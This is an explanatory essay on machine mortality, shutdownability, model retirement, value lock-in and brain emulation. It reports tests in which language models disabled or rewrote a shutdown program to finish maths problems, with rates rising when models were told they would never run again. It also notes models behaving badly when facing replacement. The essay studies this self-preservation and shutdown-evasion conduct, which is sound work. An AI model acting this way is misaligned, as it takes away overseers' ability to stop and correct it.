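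Hinton has described a deeper kind of machine mortality. Ordinary computers keep software separate from hardware, so any suitable computer can run a copy of the same network. In *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022), he considers cheap analogue hardware in which no two devices are quite alike. Each device would learn to use its own peculiarities, so its connection strengths would be useless in another device and its knowledge would die with it. Hinton calls this "mortal computation". He was interested in it because it could use very little energy, and he did not propose it as a safety measure.

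Such a machine couldn't copy itself directly, but it could teach another machine. Engineers already train one network to imitate another's answers, a method called distillation, and Hinton expected mortal machines to pass on their knowledge this way. They might pass on values too. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that a language model came to prefer owls after being trained on number sequences written by a model that preferred owls. This worked only when both models had started from the same or a very similar network, so mortal machines with different hardware might not pass on their preferences by accident, though they could still do so deliberately. By 2023 Hinton had concluded that digital systems have a great advantage, because thousands of copies can share whatever any one of them learns. Companies that chose mortal machines would give up this advantage.

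### Machines that resist being switched off

A machine can be mortal without fearing death, and it can resist shutdown without fear, as Russell's coffee-fetching robot would. People who want the benefits of mortality in a machine, such as regular replacement, therefore have to make sure it doesn't resist shutdown.

Some language models have interfered with shutdown in tests. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, describes tests in which a model worked through a series of simple mathematics problems on a computer. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would shut the model down if it requested the next problem. Some models rewrote or disabled the shutdown program so that they could finish. In Palisade's first results, OpenAI's o3 did this in 79 of 100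 runs without an instruction to allow the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 runs with one. In later tests, the highest rate was 97 per cent.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubted that the models resisted shutdown out of self-preservation. The models had been told both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and may have been unsure which came first. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda stated that allowing the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped resisting. Schlatter and colleagues also found that clearer instructions reduced resistance, but some models still interfered in some tests. Resistance increased when the prompt suggested that the model would never run again. Confusion about priorities alone can't easily explain that increase, though a model might also be imitating the many fictional characters who fight for their lives.

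Rajamanoharan and Nanda's explanation is more reassuring, because writing clearer instructions is easier than removing a survival instinct. But the behaviour still isn't harmless, since a model that disables its off-switch to finish a list of sums has done what Russell predicted, whether or not it has a survival instinct. The tasks were artificial, and companies have since replaced the models, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems.

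### Machines that do not mind when they stop

Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time. If shutdown comes at noon either way, such an agent would rather collect five coins than three. But it would have no preference between five coins with a shutdown at noon and nine coins with a shutdown at six.

This differs from ordinary indifference. Somebody who is indifferent between tea and coffee will choose tea if it comes with a free biscuit. Thornley wants an agent that still has no preference between shutting down at noon and at six when someone adds a coin to one option, so that a small gain doesn't lead it to delay its shutdown. Interfering with an off-switch usually uses up time or money, so the agent would end up with fewer coins than it could have had in the time it runs. The only benefit would be a change in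 how long it runs, which it doesn't care about.

Thornley and colleagues tested a training method for this in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2024). Simple simulated agents moved around a grid to collect coins and could press a button that delayed their shutdown. In simplified form, the reward was

*R* = λⁿ × *c*/*m*

where *c* is the value of the coins the agent collected, *m* is the most it could have collected in a run of that length, and *n* is how often it had already chosen that length in the current series. The constant λ is below 1. If λ is 0.9 and an agent has already chosen the long run twice, another perfect long run earns 0.81, while a perfect short run earns 1. The agents learned to choose between short and long runs more or less at random, and to collect nearly as much as they could in either.

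Random choices on a small grid don't prove that a far more capable agent would lack a preference about its shutdown. Designers also have to decide whether an agent has stopped if its copy is still running elsewhere. If only the original counts, the agent might start a copy whenever this helped it collect more coins, and people would then have to shut down the copy as well. The proposal would make it easier for people to step in, but it doesn't give the agent any reason to avoid harming them while it is running.

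Anthropic has taken the different approach of making retirement less final. In November 2025 it committed to keeping the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. It also said it would interview models before retiring them and record their preferences about future models, though it did not promise to act on those preferences. One of its reasons was that some Claude models had behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement.

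Storing a retired model instead of deleting it should give the model less reason to resist retirement if it cares about its own survival. Storage would not satisfy a model that cares about achieving a goal, such as winning chess games, because it can't pursue that goal while stored. A policy of never deleting models also gives up the permanence of human death. The company still replaces each model with the next, but a retired model could run again if the company changed its mind or somebody stole the files.

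### Values that could last for ever

Death also changes what a society believes. The sociologists Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey studied surveys that questioned the same Americans several times, and reported in 2020 that most adults' attitudes are fairly settled. Opinion did shift on some prominent issues, such as gay rights, but much social change seems to happen as younger people replace older ones. If the most powerful people stopped dying, this source of change would weaken.

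Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that artificial general intelligence could let an institution keep the same values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. Human institutions change partly because their leaders die and the successors interpret the founders' wishes differently. A machine's values would be digital information, which people already know how to preserve. If an institution keeps three copies of each digit, each with a 1 per cent chance of corruption between inspections, and uses the majority value, that value will be wrong about 0.03 per cent of the time. More copies and more frequent repairs make errors rarer.

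Storing the values accurately would not settle how they apply to a new situation. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the institution could restart a stored copy of the original system and ask for its judgement, which no country can do with the people who wrote its constitution. If the machines currently in charge had drifted from those values, the institution could reset them.

The argument is about what would become possible, and it assumes that engineers can give machines the intended values and that one institution, or a group of allied ones, is strong enough to withstand revolts and foreign rivals. Permanent values could be good ones, such as a ban on genocide. But if people in most earlier centuries had been able to make their values permanent, they would have preserved slavery, and no later generation would have come to power to abolish it.

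A rule could force reconsideration without anybody's death. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson calculated from mortality tables that most of the adults alive at any time would be dead within about 19 years, and proposed that every law and constitution should expire after that period. James Madison replied that regular expiry would encourage harmful factions. The wars over royal successions make his objection easy to understand. Jefferson's rule would also need somebody to enforce it, and an undying ruler would have strong reason to renew its own mandate. Such a ruler's values could come from a human. Finnveden and colleagues also consider preserving a human mind in digital form, which would let a dictator's own judgement survive his death.

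## A copied human mind with power over its peers

A brain emulation is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. A copy of a dictator would still act like a dictator, but the argument from human harmlessness looks much stronger if the person copied is kind and honest. If emulation worked, nobody would have to write a reward function for sympathy, because the copy would have the original's pity, shame and pride. It would resemble a person in its behaviour, learning and motives, and differ only in its circumstances.

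Suppose the original is Maria, a conscientious nurse. On fast enough hardware, her emulation could think a thousand times faster than she does and live through a century in about five weeks. It could start a million copies of itself and restore any of them from a backup. Anyone with access to the program, perhaps including the emulation, could edit its memories or reduce its capacity for guilt. It would need electricity and computers, but no food, sleep or doctors. Its only equals might soon be its own copies. Other people could not outvote, outwit or outlive it, so their safety would depend almost entirely on Maria's character.

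### How to copy a brain

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes three steps for emulating a brain. First, a laboratory would preserve the brain, cut it into very thin slices and image them under a microscope. Software would then trace the neurons, find their connections and estimate how each neuron responds to the others. Finally, a computer would run the resulting model, linked to a simulated body and surroundings. The body could be fairly crude, since simple models of nutrients and hormones might be enough to make the emulation hungry. The engineers would need to know how the parts of a brain work, but not how those parts together produce kindness.

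The plan assumes that below some scale the details stop mattering, much as a programmer can ignore the individual electrons in a computer. Most experts at a 2007 workshop thought an emulation would have to include at least the firing of individual neurons, and perhaps some of the chemistry inside them. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that an electrical model would divide the neurons into 10¹⁵ compartments, update each one 10,000 times a second and spend about 1,000 operations on each update:

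10¹⁵ × 10⁴ × 10³ = 10²² operations per second

They calculated that $1 million might buy this much computing power by 2033 if supercomputers kept improving at the same rate, or by 2068 at the slower rate of ordinary computers. They concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if such a model is detailed enough.

Scanning and modelling are further behind. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), no method can yet record every spike from nearly all the neurons in any animal's brain at once. The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 for a young zebrafish. At that price, mapping the roughly 10¹¹ neurons in a human brain would still cost about $10 trillion. Researchers also can't yet infer the strength of each connection from the mapped structure alone.

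The most advanced claims of brain emulation concern flies. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body* reports that Eon Systems connected a model of more than 125,000 neurons to a virtual fly, which then produced several kinds of behaviour. Eon had not released the link between brain and body, which was the new part of the work. Experts cited in Türkiye Gazetesi's *İlk kez bir canlının beyni bilgisayara yüklendi* objected that running a static wiring map in a physics engine is not the same as uploading a fly's mind. Google has since mapped a male fly's whole central nervous system, with over 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. Eon hopes to emulate a mouse brain of 70 million neurons within two years, but a human brain has more than a thousand times as many.

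An emulation must also behave like the original for the same reasons. Zanichelli and colleagues contrast an emulation with a language model trained on a person's diary. If a friend asked about a childhood holiday that Maria's diary never mentioned, the language model would probably invent one, while a true emulation would remember the holiday or admit that it couldn't. The language model might also write kind things without having whatever makes Maria kind.

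Even a nearly perfect emulation of Maria could lack her conscience. Current brain models mostly leave out neuromodulation, in which chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine adjust whole networks of neurons. Yet drugs that act on these two chemicals changed how much Crockett's participants minded hurting a stranger. An emulation with a defect in neuromodulation, or in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, might remember Maria's childhood and do her job well but care less about her patients. Her friends might not notice the defect until the emulation had something to gain by hurting one of them.

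### Whether emulations would be a safe route to powerful machines

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom discusses "augmentation", which is making a mind more intelligent when its motives are already acceptable. Emulation suits this strategy because people understand human character better than that of an alien machine and could choose someone exceptionally good to copy. But enhancing the copy might corrupt its motives. Research on emulation could also first produce a machine that borrows some of the brain's methods without copying any particular person's values. This would be Byrnes's brain-like AGI, with its missing reward function.

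Emulations might also build more capable artificial minds, so people would still face the danger they had hoped to avoid. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon accepts that emulation is "not a stable resting point" but suggests that it may help people build safe AI. A thousand fast copies of a careful safety researcher could do a great deal of work in a year. This helps only if emulation comes before AGI. Byrnes considers asking a brain-like AGI to invent the scanning technology but thinks this is unlikely to work, because the AGI might have only months before somebody built a dangerous rival.

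Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, argue that emulation would probably be safer sooner than later, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. By that reasoning, the danger has grown since 2014, because computers have improved and human emulation is still far off. They also think the risk depends heavily on computer security. If owners can protect their processors, emulation should be comparatively safe, but if attackers can easily steal computing time, it is more likely to destabilise international politics. They tentatively thought the first was more likely, and therefore leaned towards open research. The attack on Hugging Face by hundreds of AI agents in July 2026 is a reason to be less hopeful about security.

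The economist Robin Hanson expects competition to decide what emulations are like. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he forecasts an economy that doubles about every month, in which most workers are copies of fewer than a thousand unusually productive people. Because employers can make another copy whenever a worker earns more than the rent on a computer, wages fall until they barely cover that rent. Biological humans can't live on such wages and must live off property instead. Hanson thinks emulations might respect that property because they would depend on the same laws to protect their own. This is again the argument from mutual dependence, and it weakens if emulations can agree to exclude humans.

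Shulman (2010) argues in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that copies could agree very well. He describes groups of related emulations whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group's goals. An employer could save an emulated worker's state when she was rested and alert, start a copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. This might multiply output several times, but only if the copies didn't try to escape deletion. Some people might accept deletion because they would regard it as no worse than forgetting an evening. Others would accept it for a cause, as soldiers accept death.

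Maria might refuse to make copies that live for only an hour. A rival who was willing could do the same work more cheaply, and Maria's emulations would no longer be able to afford their computers. Competition could therefore fill the world with emulations unlike her, even if no emulation changed its character. Shulman adds that groups who accept such short-lived copies might be more willing to go to war. If a first strike destroys the enemy but retaliation kills 90 per cent of the attackers, each ordinary citizen faces a 90 per cent chance of death, while a group that deletes and replaces its members every day is used to such losses.

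The same loyalty could also prevent wars. Two groups that distrusted each other could staff a joint inspection team with copies from both sides, and regularly restore the inspectors to an earlier state so that they took no secrets home. A single trusted group could police dangerous weapons or defend a democratic constitution, but it could also enforce a permanent tyranny. Shulman therefore recommends choosing and testing the first emulations carefully. Even well-chosen emulations would need outside criticism, because a million copies of Maria would share her blind spots. If she failed to recognise some practice as abuse, her copies would probably not report it.

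### Whether virtue needs a witness

All these plans depend on whether a good person stays good once nobody can resist her. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* presents this question as a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist, who each represent part of Byrnes's own thinking.

When Byrnes is about to say something dishonest, he pictures getting caught and feeling ashamed. The pessimist argues that he can picture this because it might really happen. A sufficiently powerful mind could devise lies whose exposure it couldn't imagine, and then nothing would restrain it. On this view, Approval Reward makes people of similar power cooperate because they can catch and shame each other, but it wouldn't protect people from a superintelligence.

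The optimist replies that people also care how they would look to someone who can't see them, such as Jesus or a cartoon character. People don't try to win a cartoon character's admiration by brainwashing it. The example of Jesus is weaker, because a believer thinks Jesus is watching. Byrnes's own feelings are better evidence for the optimist. He dreads being caught in a lie even when the listener wouldn't mind it, yet he happily contradicts people in public when he is sure he is right, though they will think less of him. So he seems to be protecting his picture of himself as honest and correct more than his reputation.

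The disagreement can be put in a simple formula. Let *g* be what someone gains by lying, *p* the chance of being caught, *S* the shame and punishment that would follow, and *v* the self-respect lost whether or not anyone finds out. Lying is attractive when

*g* > *pS* + *v*

Suppose *S* is 100. If *v* is zero, as the pessimist fears, a 10 per cent chance of exposure deters any lie worth less than 10, but a 0.1 per cent chance deters only lies worth less than 0.1. If *v* is 20, the same fall in *p* lowers the threshold only from 30 to 20.1, so the optimist's kind of honesty mostly remains even when exposure is unlikely. But power also raises *g*, the gain from lying, which might be an afternoon off for a nurse and a whole country for a ruler. For pride to be enough, *v* has to grow with the stakes. In many people it does, since they would feel far worse about betraying a country than about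 skipping work, but nobody knows whether it keeps growing as the stakes rise further.

The pessimist also argues that pride may last for a while without witnesses but then fade unless real approval and exposure sometimes renew it. The optimist hopes that engineers could find whatever brain setting makes this renewal necessary and change it in a machine. The pessimist doubts this because of the dilemma over when to stop correcting a machine. If its feelings about honesty kept changing with experience, years of successful lying might wear them down. An emulation of Maria would inherit her setting, and changing it would make the emulation a less faithful copy of her.

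Byrnes concludes that some virtues can survive extreme inequality of power, but only if the mind acquires them in the right way. He also warns against mistaking caution for kindness, because a ruthless machine that feared exposure would wait until it had a better plan.

### People with power and people without witnesses

In Plato's *Republic*, a shepherd finds a ring that makes him invisible and uses it to seduce the queen and kill the king. Researchers have tested a milder version of his situation by having participants roll a die in private and paying them according to the number they report, so nobody can prove that any one of them lied. Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond pooled 90 such studies, with more than 44,000 participants, in *Preferences for Truth-Telling* (2019). On average, participants gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying.

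For *Civic Honesty Around the Globe* (2019), Alain Cohn and colleagues handed more than 17,000 "lost" wallets to employees at hotels, banks and other public places in 40 countries. Employees contacted the owner 40 per cent of the time if the wallet had no money in it, and 51 per cent of the time if it held about $13. In three countries where the researchers also tried about $94, the rate rose to 72 per cent. The researchers think that keeping more money would have made people feel more like thieves. This is good evidence for the optimist, since honesty increased with the temptation. But these people were unobserved only briefly, after a lifetime among others who could catch them, so the pessimist can still argue that their pride had recently been renewed.

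Cases of great power are harder to interpret. Optimists can cite Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for about 30 years and, in Byrnes's judgement, stayed "pretty sane and humble". But Byrnes acknowledges that Lee did not have absolute power, and not everybody found him restrained. His government imprisoned the opposition politician Chia Thye Poh in 1966 and held him without trial for more than 22 years.

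George Washington showed great restraint towards fellow citizens whose respect he wanted, but much less towards people in his power. He gave up command of a victorious army in 1783 and the presidency in 1797. Yet when Ona Judge, an enslaved woman, escaped from his household in 1796, he sent men to bring her back, and he provided for the freedom of the people he owned only in his will. Pride may have guided him in both cases, since many of the men he admired also owned slaves. Even if the optimist is right that pride restrains people when no one is watching, it protects only those whom a person's ideal of himself requires him to protect.

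Such cases can't settle the dispute. People who win great power are not a random sample, and historians often rely on records left by rulers and their friends. Successful secret crimes leave no record, which makes the powerful look better than they are. Rulers' enemies may also exaggerate their faults. Above all, every ruler so far has depended on guards, officials and cooks, and has known that any of them might turn on him. The honest leaders in Bendahan's experiment did grow more corrupt, but they had only a tiny fraction of the power Maria's emulation might have, and nobody has observed a decent person with that much.

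### Whether a good person would stay good for centuries

Even if Maria resisted every temptation at first, her character might change over time. Suppose, for illustration, that each year of experience brings a 1 per cent chance of a serious change for the worse. Her chance of remaining decent would be 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67 per cent, after 40 more years, and about 5 per cent after 300. An emulation running a thousand times faster than a person would go through 300 years of experience in under four months. If a million copies ran at this speed, about 10,000 would change seriously for the worse in the first nine hours.

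Most adults' attitudes seem fairly settled, so the true rate may be much lower. But nobody has lived for 300 years, and Maria's assurance that she wouldn't change would be weak evidence. In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson questioned more than 19,000 people and found that they expected to change less over the next ten years than people ten years older reported having changed. Hanson instead thinks emulated minds would grow inflexible after a century or two of experience, which would preserve their values but leave them unable to adapt to a changing world.

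Self-modification could make the change much faster. Like any agent with a reason to protect its present goals, Maria should refuse an edit that would make her cruel, but she might accept a smaller one. An emulated nurse who found the suffering around her unbearable could reasonably reduce her distress by 1 per cent, and this slightly tougher version of her would then decide on the next reduction. Scott Alexander describes the same problem in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012), where somebody offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1 per cent more willing to murder. Each pill makes him more willing to accept the next offer. Alexander suggests setting a limit in advance and arranging to lose something valuable by crossing it, but an emulation with no equals would have nobody to enforce the loss.

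As another defence, Shulman suggests replacing each copy after a short period of work with a fresh one from the same saved state, before its values can drift. This would also stop the copies from learning from their moral mistakes. Byrnes describes this as a dilemma. People can't predict what a mind will want after radical changes in technology and knowledge if they don't fix a value such as the wrongness of torture, but fixing it prevents moral growth and may leave the mind with rules that no longer make sense.

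Maria could try to allow good changes and block bad ones by keeping an unaltered copy of herself with a veto over every change. The old copy might reject a real moral improvement because it hadn't had the experiences that led to it. It would also be slower and less capable than the mind it was supposed to supervise, and that mind would have to keep choosing to run and obey it.
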